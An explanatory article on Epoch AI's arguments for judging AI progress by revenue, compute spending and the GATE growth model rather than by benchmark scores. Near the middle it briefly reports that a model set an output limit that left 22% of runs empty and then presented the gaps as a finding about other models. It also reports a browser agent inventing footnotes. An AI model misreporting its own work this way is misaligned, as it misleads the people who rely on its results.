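# Epoch AI's case for tracking AI progress through economic indicators rather than benchmarks

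## Why high test scores have not meant equal economic value

Epoch AI is a research institute that studies trends in artificial intelligence. It tests AI models and publishes data on them, on the chips and data centers that run them, and on the companies that sell them. Epoch AI reported that the most visited page on its site in 2025 was the landing page of its Benchmarking Hub, a public database of test results. It also publishes a weekly newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, of shorter and more opinionated signed essays. These give their authors' views, which Epoch AI as a whole does not necessarily endorse.

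Several of Epoch's writers have repeatedly asked how to measure AI progress. The usual measure is a test score. But models have gone from failing to near-perfect scores on one test after another, while the effects on the wider economy have come more slowly than many people expected from those scores. Some of the writers therefore look at what customers pay for AI or what companies invest in it, while others want better tests.

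### What a benchmark is and how it wears out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is among the best known. Experts wrote the questions and then tried each other's, which showed, for example, that physicists found the chemistry questions very hard. Even with free use of the web, a person cannot simply look up the answers, and has to combine several pieces of knowledge and reason a little. Developers usually quote scores on GPQA Diamond, a selected subset.

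In Epoch AI's May 2026 podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, described the history of GPQA, a test that dates from the end of 2023. Scores jumped around the release of o1, an early OpenAI "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Some mathematics benchmarks stopped being useful at that point. By Burnham's estimate, GPQA lasted until the winter of 2025, a long time compared with the many tests that last only months. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*, which Epoch AI also published in May 2026, gave GPQA as the emblematic example of a saturated benchmark.

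A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. If one model answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly and another answers 96, luck or a mistake in the answer key could explain the difference. The next model may be far more capable than either, but it can score at most four or five points higher.

When models approach the top score on a benchmark, it becomes hard to rank them, but a harder and more expensive test can fix that. Added difficulty doesn't solve a separate problem, which is that scores may not track useful work even when models have plenty of room to improve. For example, a test could be built on a quirk of language models, like their old trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". Models might do badly on it for years, and it would still separate better models from worse ones, but employers would learn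 nothing from the results. A saturated test, on the other hand, can still be informative. Burnham thinks a model with top marks on GPQA really can answer other self-contained science questions of that kind, though GPQA was never designed to measure how much this helps a working chemist.

Tom Adamczewski, a senior research engineer who builds benchmarks at Epoch, was less comfortable about this in the same Epoch AI episode. He said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would solve questions like GPQA's, he would have predicted much bigger effects on the economy and society than had appeared by the time models scored about 50%. He attributed this partly to his own naivety, but he also suspects a pattern in which people design a test to stand for a broad ability, and models do very well on it without being quite as useful as expected.

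The comparison is loose, because his recollection is not a recorded forecast and a model that gets half the questions wrong has not solved them, but it is still a notable concession from someone who builds benchmarks. Burnham replied that people had expected more from benchmarks than they should have, and that the effects were large anyway if one counted the large sums invested in AI and the growing revenue from customers. On Burnham's reading, the scores were a correct sign that something big was coming but a misleading guide to what form it would take and when.

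### Why the tests came out so simple

*The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts*, a 2025 Gradient Updates essay, argues that the mismatch arose because researchers underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2016, language models were nowhere near capable of economically useful tasks, so the people working on them tended not to consider such uses. They built tests that were cheap, simple and self-contained, and these became too easy for the models sooner than expected. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) adds that benchmark designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what people can do, and that developers sometimes train their models to the test, much as a school might drill its pupils for the SAT.

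Underestimation alone does not explain the gap between test scores and economic value, which remained after researchers set out to test real work. OpenAI built GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from a wide range of occupations. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), senior researcher Anson Ho estimated that measuring human performance alone cost roughly $700,000, at about seven hours of expert time per task and $75 an hour, and that the full cost probably ran into the millions. Soon after the benchmark's release, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the industry experts, but Ho, writing in February 2026, still found the economic effects of AI muted.

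A model doing a GDPval task receives the documents it needs and a clear instruction, and produces a document. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks. They concluded that progress on them should go along with real usefulness, but that high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions. Florian Brand compares such tasks to fixing a bug in a program, a comparison Burnham repeated on the podcast. AI agents took over much of that work and changed how programmers spend their day, without replacing programmers as a profession.

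Ho attributes the gap to the benchmark format. Benchmarks have to run quickly, often and without human graders, which pushes their makers toward clean tasks with a definite end. This explanation seems right but incomplete, since GDPval used human graders and its tasks were still tidy. Human grading removes one constraint, but someone still has to separate each task from its context.

*Where's my ten minute AGI?*, which Epoch AI published in its newsletter in 2025, looks further at what is lost when work is divided into separate tasks. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The essay starts from a result by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR measured how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate. For the best models at the time, this was about an hour,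 and the figure was doubling every seven months. Most emails take less than an hour to write, which raises the question of why people were still writing them.

Part of the reason is that such a figure applies only to the domain where it was measured. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer chores that took people a median of 112 seconds, the best AI systems of the time completed a little over 40% of the tasks, compared with about 73% for people. The method behind the figure, if applied to chess, would have shown computers of the early 1990s doing tasks that take people hours or days.

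Reliability matters as well, and here the essay has some arithmetic. Suppose the odds of success fall in proportion as tasks get longer. If H is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, the length at which it succeeds with probability p is then

H × (1 − p) / p.

A model with a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes completes half of the tasks that take people that long. Its horizon would be 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, which is about what METR found, and about 36 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is rough, because METR warned that its data were too thin for estimates at such extremes, and people also failed many of the longer tasks, some out of boredom or because the pay rewarded giving up early. Models have since improved, and in February 2026 Ho cited horizons of five to seven hours. But a job that tolerates only one error in a hundred would still limit them to tasks a small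 fraction of that length.

Office tasks also depend on context that an AI assistant may not have. To answer an email about a job, an assistant has to know whether its user wants the job and when that user is free. To follow up on a conversation, it has to know what the two people said. Benchmark designers supply such information or choose tasks that don't require it, but in an office people know much of it without having written it down.

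The models may already have been good enough, and people may have been slow to adopt them. Diffusion, the spread of an existing technology to more users and uses, takes time. The essay cites a 2025 survey in which 27% of respondents had never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said the tools were not helpful, required or used in their work, while only 14% said they did not understand how to use them and 12% said they did not trust them. The essay calls this weak evidence, and people who have never used a tool are not the best judges of it. Slow adoption and missing abilities could easily both contribute, and neither test scores nor a survey like this can separate their effects.

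### Ho's attempt to automate his own job

Ho responded to these problems by giving up some rigor and testing AI on real work. In the February 2026 Epoch AI essay, he picked three tasks that people at Epoch had done, with a bias toward his own work, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an AI agent to do it. He judged each result by whether he would use it.

For the first, he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to rebuild the web page for GATE, Epoch's simulation of how AI automation might affect economic growth. GATE has more than forty parameters. Claude Code had the academic paper, the original page and a description of the graphs. It produced a site that worked and looked good, but many of the site's predictions differed vastly from the official version's, and it lacked a feature for comparing scenarios.

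Next, Ho had Claude Opus 4.5 write an article he had already written himself, on how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. The draft had no graphs, omitted some of the survey questions, and explained one result with claims he could find no basis for. He gave about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. The revisions fixed some problems but introduced new ones, and he judged it easier to start from scratch.

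The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, which hosts the newsletter. This dull work takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working in a browser, could not copy the whole text, and on a second try it began reading the document one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers.

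| Task | Ho's chance of success by the end of 2026 | Ho's date for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the GATE web page | 10% | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article on both sites | 10% | Mid-2028 |

He was surprised to predict that AI would be able to build the web page before it could write the article, since he finds writing an article easier. He based the date for the web page on METR's time horizons, which were doubling about twice a year, but admitted to going by feel for the article. He chose a later date for the article because AI companies have more reason to work on programming than on writing, and because good writing is harder to score. The United States has about 1.7 million programming jobs at a median of $133,000, compared with some 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Once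 AI can do these tasks, he expects to spend his time on others that it cannot do, so he did not conclude that he would be out of work by 2029.

A trial like this can show that particular agents failed at particular pieces of real work under ordinary working conditions, and where they failed. It can't provide a failure rate, because Ho looked for tasks that should be hard for AI, wrote the instructions himself and judged the results, in one case against an article he had written. He conceded that more practiced users might have got more out of the same models. He proposed that economists, lawyers, mathematicians and others repeat the exercise in their own jobs.

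In October 2026, Epoch researchers reported how six models did on 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and interactive data tools. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt with no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Hong and colleagues reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading rubric's items on average. They count that as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those outputs if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models being tested.

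The researchers' explanation for the slow economic effect is that work that is 65% acceptable may help, but a person still has to check and fix it, so the large saving comes only when a task no longer needs that person. One task, making a basic chart, did reach that point. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try, so the researchers dropped the task from the evaluation, and Epoch now partly automates it. If they are right, scores could rise for a long time with modest economic effect, and the effect could then arrive fairly quickly, one task after another. This is plausible, but one employer's rubric is weak evidence for a claim about the whole economy. In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met Epoch's standard for employees. Hong's set of tasks is wider than Ho's, though the areas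 overlap, and the results do not settle Ho's forecasts.

### What the authors claim

Ho's essay makes about the harshest criticism of benchmarks by any Epoch writer, calling the attempt to foresee job automation with complex benchmarks "fundamentally flawed", but it recommends testing AI on messier tasks with human judges. The expanded version of his trial is itself a benchmark, with set tasks and a grading rubric, and Epoch lists it among its own. Adamczewski wants to learn from the disappointment over GPQA to design a better test. Burnham still defends benchmarks, most recently in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). Tracking economic indicators rather than benchmarks is a stronger position than most of these writers hold, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to Epoch, since the essays are signed opinion.

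One argument in the newsletter even counts against economic indicators, at least as a guide to the distant future. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) objects to forecasts that start from present abilities, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Erdil, a former Epoch researcher, reconstructs the estimate roughly as follows. AI can affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and automation would be profitable for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. A cost saving of 15% on each raises productivity there by 17.6%, and 4.6% of 17.6% is about 0.8%. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for a somewhat better version of the AI available at the time, but it leaves out every task that AI could not yet do at all, and he expects most of the gains to come from those tasks. A record of what customers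 have bought so far would leave them out too.

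## Revenue as a measure of AI progress

Erdil objects to forecasts that start from present abilities, but in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) he used present revenue to forecast when AI would be able to do all remote work. No benchmark measures that ability, and general impressions of progress do not help much because nobody knows how impressive a model must be before it can do most office jobs. He concluded that revenue was probably the most reliable trend to extend.

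### The case for counting money

Revenue is appealing as a measure partly because it is hard to fake. Developers can train a model to do well on a benchmark, but customers tend to stop paying for a product that is no use to them. Companies can still inflate the figure, for example by selling below cost or by multiplying an unusually good month by 12 to get an annual figure. Selling below cost does not seem to explain much of Anthropic's revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from the company's updated filing for a stock market listing that it made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, but had a profit margin of 15% before stock-based pay and some charitable charges.

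Revenue also weights tasks by how much buyers pay for them, whereas GPQA counts every question equally. But buyers usually gain more than they pay, and revenue leaves out AI that companies use in their own laboratories before selling it. If the gain were ten times the price, American sales of $600 billion a year would mean a benefit of $6 trillion, about a fifth of the country's output, so AI could transform the economy while AI companies' sales still looked fairly small. The multiplier is a guess, and it could be much lower where AI merely takes sales from older products. If revenue triples every year, though, a tenfold error in the multiplier shifts the forecast date for reaching a given benefit by only about two years.

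Finally, forecasters can compare revenue with meaningful quantities such as the world's total wages or output, while a score of 90% on a test has no such counterpart. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives revenue some weight but objects that it is unclear what level would count as AGI. Total wages are an awkward threshold because if AI did all remote work at a tenth of the present cost, its sellers could earn far less than the workers had. Anyone waiting for revenue to match wages would then miss the change.

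### Erdil's extrapolation from Nvidia's sales

Erdil used the revenue of Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips. Nvidia publishes its accounts every quarter. Its customers include AI laboratories, large technology companies and other owners of data centers, so its sales cover more of the industry than any one laboratory's would.

Erdil's threshold was what the world pays for remote work. In the United States, labor receives about 60% of output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, so these jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The country produces roughly a quarter of world output, so he multiplied by four to get about $30 trillion. He lowered this to $20 trillion because such jobs make up a smaller share of wages in most other countries.

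At a constant rate of growth, Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. The rate is roughly a doubling every year. Seven doublings multiply revenue by 128, enough to get to $20 trillion from about $156 billion, which was close to Nvidia's annualized revenue in early 2025. (Annualized revenue, or run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.)

Erdil thought this path unrealistic. Since early 2023, Nvidia had been adding a fairly steady $20 billion of annualized revenue each quarter, and at that pace it would take about 250 years to reach the threshold. He considered that estimate far too pessimistic but took the trend as a sign that growth was slowing. He also cited internet companies as a precedent. Their combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice more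 since 2000.

Erdil's forecast falls between the two paths. If revenue grew by a fixed amount each year, its growth rate would halve with each doubling, but in his forecast the rate falls by about 30%. He also estimated when the world's AI chips would match the computing power of its human brains. His median estimate for the automation of all remote work was about 20 years, and he gave it a 30% chance within ten. AI might prevent the slowdown by speeding up the economy that produces it, but he expects that only after AI has automated much of the economy.

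The growth did not slow over the next year and a half. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, or $463 billion annualized, about twice as much as a year before. Linear growth of $20 billion per quarter over the seven quarters since Erdil's starting point would have brought annualized revenue to about $296 billion. Exponential growth would have brought it to between $450 billion and $525 billion, depending on whether one uses his figure of eight years or seven. Actual revenue was therefore near the low end of the exponential range. Over the preceding year, Nvidia added about $58 billion of annualized revenue per quarter, almost three times the linear rate.

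From $463 billion, Nvidia needs about 5.4 more doublings to reach $20 trillion. At one doubling a year, it would get there in the spring of 2032, at the early end of the range Erdil calculated in 2025. Growth ran at roughly 70% a year in the first nine months and 100% in the following twelve, though he had expected it to fall. This is strong evidence against the linear path and some evidence against his preferred forecast. But Nvidia had only about one and a half doublings in those 21 months, too few to predict the next five with much confidence.

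### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Nvidia's customers buy chips partly for services they hope to sell later, so its revenue can rise before revenue from AI services does. The revenue of the companies that make the models is closer to what users pay. Epoch AI began publishing these companies' revenue figures in a public database with *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025).

Epoch's researchers collect the figures from company announcements, executives' statements and press reports, many of which rely on insiders or leaked documents. They rate each figure "Confident" or "Likely", depending on the source and on how specific the report is. Most of the revenue figures are run rates, but they are calculated in different ways. Some reports give recurring revenue, which excludes one-off sales, and in other cases the researchers multiply a quarter's revenue by four. Epoch AI warns that no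 single figure is completely reliable. The database concentrates on companies whose main business is AI, so it includes little about what Google earns from its models.

You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, add OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue together because some of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with its larger rival. The combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. It grew about threefold in 2024 and more than fourfold in 2025, and its annualized pace in 2026 was 7.5-fold. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year, and growth normally slows as they get bigger. You and Bye found the growth in 2025 surprising and the acceleration in 2026 "simply astonishing".

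Revenue that triples every year grows about tenfold in two years and a thousandfold in six. You and Bye put the whole generative AI market at around one-thousandth of the world economy, so at that growth rate the market would "very naively" take about six years to match it. They say this is not a reasonable forecast, but it narrows the possibilities, since within six years either growth slows or AI dramatically reshapes the economy. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* had made a similar calculation in December 2025.

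| Revenue extended without a slowdown | Growth per year | Threshold | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, from early 2025 (Erdil) | About 2× | $20 trillion | 2032–33 |
| Nvidia, from late 2026 (same method) | 2× | $20 trillion | Spring 2032 |
| Leading AI companies, from $20 billion in late 2025 (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*) | 4.1× | $100 trillion | End of 2031 |
| Generative AI, from August 2026 (You and Bye) | 3× | World economy | About 2032 |

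The dates all assume that growth never slows, so their close agreement across different companies and thresholds does not make them more reliable. They depend partly on the choice of company, but far more on the rate of growth. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic kept tripling, it would pass $20 trillion in mid-2031, almost a year before Nvidia's. From $105 billion, revenue would take a little over six years to reach $100 trillion if it tripled annually, about ten if it doubled, and 31 if it grew 25% a year, which is typical of mature technology giants.

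### Anthropic overtakes OpenAI

In early 2026, Epoch AI's researchers used the same data to forecast when Anthropic's revenue would catch up with OpenAI's, and the predicted date has since arrived. They fitted a constant growth rate to each company's run rate from the point where it first reached $1 billion. Anthropic had been growing 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3.4-fold. Epoch AI projected that if both rates continued, Anthropic would catch up in August 2026, at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027. The researchers also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to 7-fold a year since July 2025, which would put the crossover in December 2026. In the newsletter, Epoch AI called this kind of extrapolation "an aggressive way to forecast revenues", and both companies expected slower growth than the trend lines implied.

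The forecast was too cautious. According to You and Bye, the two companies' combined annualized revenue was about $55 billion at the end of March, and Anthropic's had more than tripled from $9 billion since the start of the year. Anthropic was therefore above $27 billion and OpenAI at no more than $28 billion, so Anthropic probably overtook OpenAI around then. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's run rate passed $47 billion in May. It reached $65 billion by the end of July, compared with $40 billion for OpenAI in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). The crossover fell within the forecast's 90% interval, but it came about five months before the central date and at much lower revenue than predicted. The version of the forecast with a slowdown, which fitted the past data somewhat better, missed by even more.

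Part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from how the two companies count revenue. Both sell access to their models through cloud platforms, which keep some of what the customer pays. You and Bye explain that Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. If a customer spends $100 and the platform keeps $30, Anthropic records $100 and OpenAI records $70. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found the same practice in Anthropic's October 2026 filing.

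The difference in method makes the March date doubtful, because the companies were then almost level. It is much less likely to explain the gap in the third quarter, when Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and OpenAI had $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. To close that gap, the difference in method would have to account for about 40% of Anthropic's revenue.

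The quarterly results are also a useful check on Epoch's database. The two companies' revenue for the quarter, multiplied by four, comes to $108 billion, very close to the $105 billion that You and Bye took mostly from press reports.

### Signs of a slowdown

In August, You and Bye saw hints that growth was slowing during 2026. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first three months of the year, then took about four months to double again, though they warn that the dates and figures are too uncertain for these growth estimates to be exact.

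Later figures show the same trend. Nolan reported that Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third. The increase in dollars also fell, from $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, but its run rate then stopped rising. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), the run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections.

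It is too early to call this the slowdown that Erdil expected. Two flat months at one company are weak evidence, and growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 over a year, the same as in 2025. But the 7.5-fold pace of early 2026 has not lasted, and a forecast that extended it would already be much too high.

### Better models or more customers

Revenue can grow because models improve or because more people start using existing models. You and Bye think both have played a large part. If models stopped improving tomorrow, they would almost certainly expect revenue to keep rising for a while as adoption spread. So a year of rising revenue is weak evidence that models improved that year.

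Revenue growth that looks like one long exponential may be a series of bursts, each starting when models become good enough for a new use. OpenAI made about $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its revenue to an annualized $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have set off a similar burst when they became good enough, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Such a burst fades once most of the likely customers have signed up, though another may follow if models learn to handle large projects or office work outside programming. If revenue does grow this way, future growth depends on how many such capability thresholds remain, which can't be determined from past revenue.

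In his 2025 essay, Erdil estimated that the industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100, a standard Nvidia AI chip, or its equivalent, and that this figure had stayed fairly constant since the launch of ChatGPT. Models became far more capable in that time, but revenue grew in line with the number of chips companies ran, so one should be cautious about using revenue to measure progress. His estimate predates the boom in coding agents, and the ratio may have changed since.

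For readers who want to connect revenue with automation, You and Bye point to a model by the AI Futures Project. The project's second-quarter update for 2026 relates the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend this relationship to guess what revenue would correspond to an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

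Tying revenue to capability rather than to the calendar lets the forecast respond to a slowdown in data center construction or to AI speeding up its own development. But capability and the number of customers have both risen over the same few years, and the fit cannot separate their effects. The forecasters acknowledge that the fit also leaves out profit margins and the share of computing power a company devotes to serving customers. Partly for such reasons, they assume that revenue is currently growing 5- to 7-fold a year, although Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year for several years.

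They also forecast the same milestone from METR's time horizons and from how much AI speeds up programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, which they find somewhat encouraging, though they acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced their choice of inputs. They give the most weight to the programmer speed-up because it is clearer how large a speed-up would correspond to an Automated Coder than how much revenue would.

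### What falling prices hide

Revenue can also understate progress, because AI has become cheaper so quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that it has fallen four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the cost of lithium batteries.

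In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did roughly as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop in price according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). That case is extreme, since at the average rate the price would have fallen about 47-fold over 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which also used Epoch's data, found a slower but still very fast decline of 5- to 10-fold a year.

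If customers kept buying the same quality at the new price, a seller would have to multiply its volume by 13 each year to keep its revenue level. Customers' bills have not fallen as fast as that price. Anthropic estimated the effect of price cuts and discounts at about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Without them, the same usage would have raised its revenue by 52% rather than 47%. Customers apparently take most of the gain as better models for similar money, and that improvement need not show up in revenue. Counting it would require a price index that holds quality constant, which Roodman's index does by holding benchmark scores constant.

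## Compute spending and the GATE model of the economy

Revenue measures what customers pay for today's models, but AI companies buy much of their compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) to develop models they will sell later. That spending contributes to the progress that later revenue reflects. Few companies would lease chips for five years if they expected demand to collapse soon, so the spending also gives a rough idea of what they and their backers expect to earn, though those expectations may be wrong.

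### What the laboratories spend

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reported that OpenAI committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget.

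Spending is an imperfect measure of computing power. In 2025 Anthropic's reported cloud bill was $6.8 billion and OpenAI's was $16.3 billion, so Anthropic spent about 42% as much. But according to an OpenAI memo to investors, Anthropic's data center capacity at the end of that year was about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's capacity may have grown mostly late in the year, or that it pays less for computing power because it uses many Amazon and Google chips. The memo might also be biased, since it gives OpenAI's estimate of a rival's capacity.

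For this reason, Epoch also estimates capacity directly, as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 100,000 at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. By then Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, but DeepMind's estimate ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it is unclear which laboratory had the most.

Only some of this compute is used to develop later models. The rest goes to inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. A rise in total compute spending could therefore mean faster research or just more customers.

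In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Their compute can therefore grow faster than the world's supply for a while as they take a larger share of it. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, a 20% share would become about 80% within five years. After that, continuing to quadruple would require the industry's capital spending, already approaching $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually. Josh You thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

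### Financing Anthropic's compute

The largest laboratories now plan to build far more than their profits could cover, so they depend on lenders. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders arranged much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026, so the debt is a fairly good test of their willingness to bet on future growth.

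Most of the money is for chips. A company created for the purpose is borrowing $34.5 billion in stages to buy Google's TPU chips, which it leases to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom, a supplier that benefits when more of these systems are deployed, will cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit, if Anthropic defaults. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data center projects. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised partial cover if Fluidstack stops paying.

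The largest portion of the chip debt backed by Broadcom pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without its backing pays 8.5%. The difference overstates the value of Broadcom's backing because the lenders without it are also repaid last.

Hutcheson concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. That seems right for the near term, but the financing is weaker evidence of confidence in Anthropic itself. Broadcom backs 87% of the chip debt, so most of those lenders are relying heavily on Broadcom's credit. The $4.5 billion better measures how much investors would risk on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of its chips.

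### How GATE works

In what You and Bye call the compute feedback loop, better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which further improves AI. GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, extends a similar loop to the whole world economy. Epoch released it in March 2025 as an interactive website, and the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), sets out the equations.

The loop begins with investment in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method halves the operations needed for a given result, each operation counts double. A dollar of hardware buys H × S units of effective compute a year, where H is the number of operations per dollar and S is the efficiency of the software. Research raises both H and S, with diminishing returns. Hardware improvements help only with new purchases, while better software also improves every chip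 already installed. Expanding the stock of chips quickly also costs much more than expanding it slowly.

Effective compute then determines which tasks AI can do. GATE treats all the work in the economy as a range of tasks, ordered from the easiest for AI to the hardest. A model's capability C depends on the compute used to train it and on how much extra inference it can use to work on a problem for longer:

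C = training compute × (maximum inference multiplier)^(1/m).

In the paper's example, m is 2 and the model can use up to 100 times the normal inference. This makes it as capable as a model with ten times the training compute. The share of tasks that AI can automate, f, is then

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [1 − log₁₀(T / C) / G].

Here f₀ is the share of tasks already automated, T is the effective compute needed to automate everything, and G is the number of tenfold increases between the point where further automation starts and T. Below that starting point f stays at f₀, and above T it is 1. Suppose f₀ is 10%, T is 10³⁶ operations and G is 5. A model with a capability of 10³³ has completed two of the five tenfold increases, so AI can automate 10% + 90% × 2/5, or 46% of tasks. Each further tenfold increase up to T adds 18 percentage points.

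Even when AI can automate a task, it needs inference compute to carry it out. GATE calculates the number of "digital workers" on a task by dividing the compute assigned to it by the compute needed to replace one person. At the default settings, a digital worker on the hardest task needs a billion times as much compute as one on the easiest. This creates a trade-off between training, which extends AI to new tasks, and inference, which puts more digital workers on tasks it can already do.

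Human and digital workers together produce the economy's output. Without an optional term for land and natural resources, which is off by default, output is

Y = A × L^0.65 × K^0.35,

where K is physical capital, A is a constant for the general level of technology, and L combines the labor on all tasks:

L = (average of xᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ).

The number of human and digital workers on task i is xᵢ. The parameter ρ determines how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. In GATE, ρ is always negative, so tasks that still need people limit how much automating the others can raise output. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

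If AI supplied unlimited labor for a third of all tasks and nothing else changed, L would rise by a factor of (2/3)^(1/ρ). At the default ρ of −0.65, L would rise by a factor of 1.87 and output by 50%. Output would nearly double if the people who used to do those tasks moved to the remaining ones. At a ρ of −5, the strictest setting available, output would rise by only 5% if they did not move. The results depend heavily on ρ, and the evidence for its default value is indirect. The default comes from a review of how easily capital and labor replace each other in the American economy, rather than how easily one labor task can replace another.

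Finally, part of the output is reinvested in chips, hardware research, software research and other capital, and the loop starts again. A "social planner", an imagined decision-maker, divides output between consumption and investment to maximize a typical household's lifetime well-being from consumption, with later years counting for less. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance exactly how much compute it will take to automate every task.

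One optional module makes the planner uncertain which of several versions of the automation formula is true. Some versions level off before full automation, though the true one always reaches it, and the planner learns which is true only as AI advances. Another module deals with R&D spillovers, the benefits of research that go to competitors and the wider economy. It makes the planner underestimate the payoff from research by a factor the user chooses, and so invest less. A third setting prevents workers from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones.

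### What GATE predicts and what happened

Epoch AI announced the model in *GATE* (2025) and reported that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. While automation was under way, economic growth could reach 6% to 60% a year, or 2 to 20 times its historical rate of about 3%. Potlogea and Ho (2025) gave more detailed results in *AI and explosive growth redux*.

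| Result | Default settings | With optional modules |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment in 2025 | 24% of world output, about $25 trillion | About 15% (spillovers and uncertainty) |
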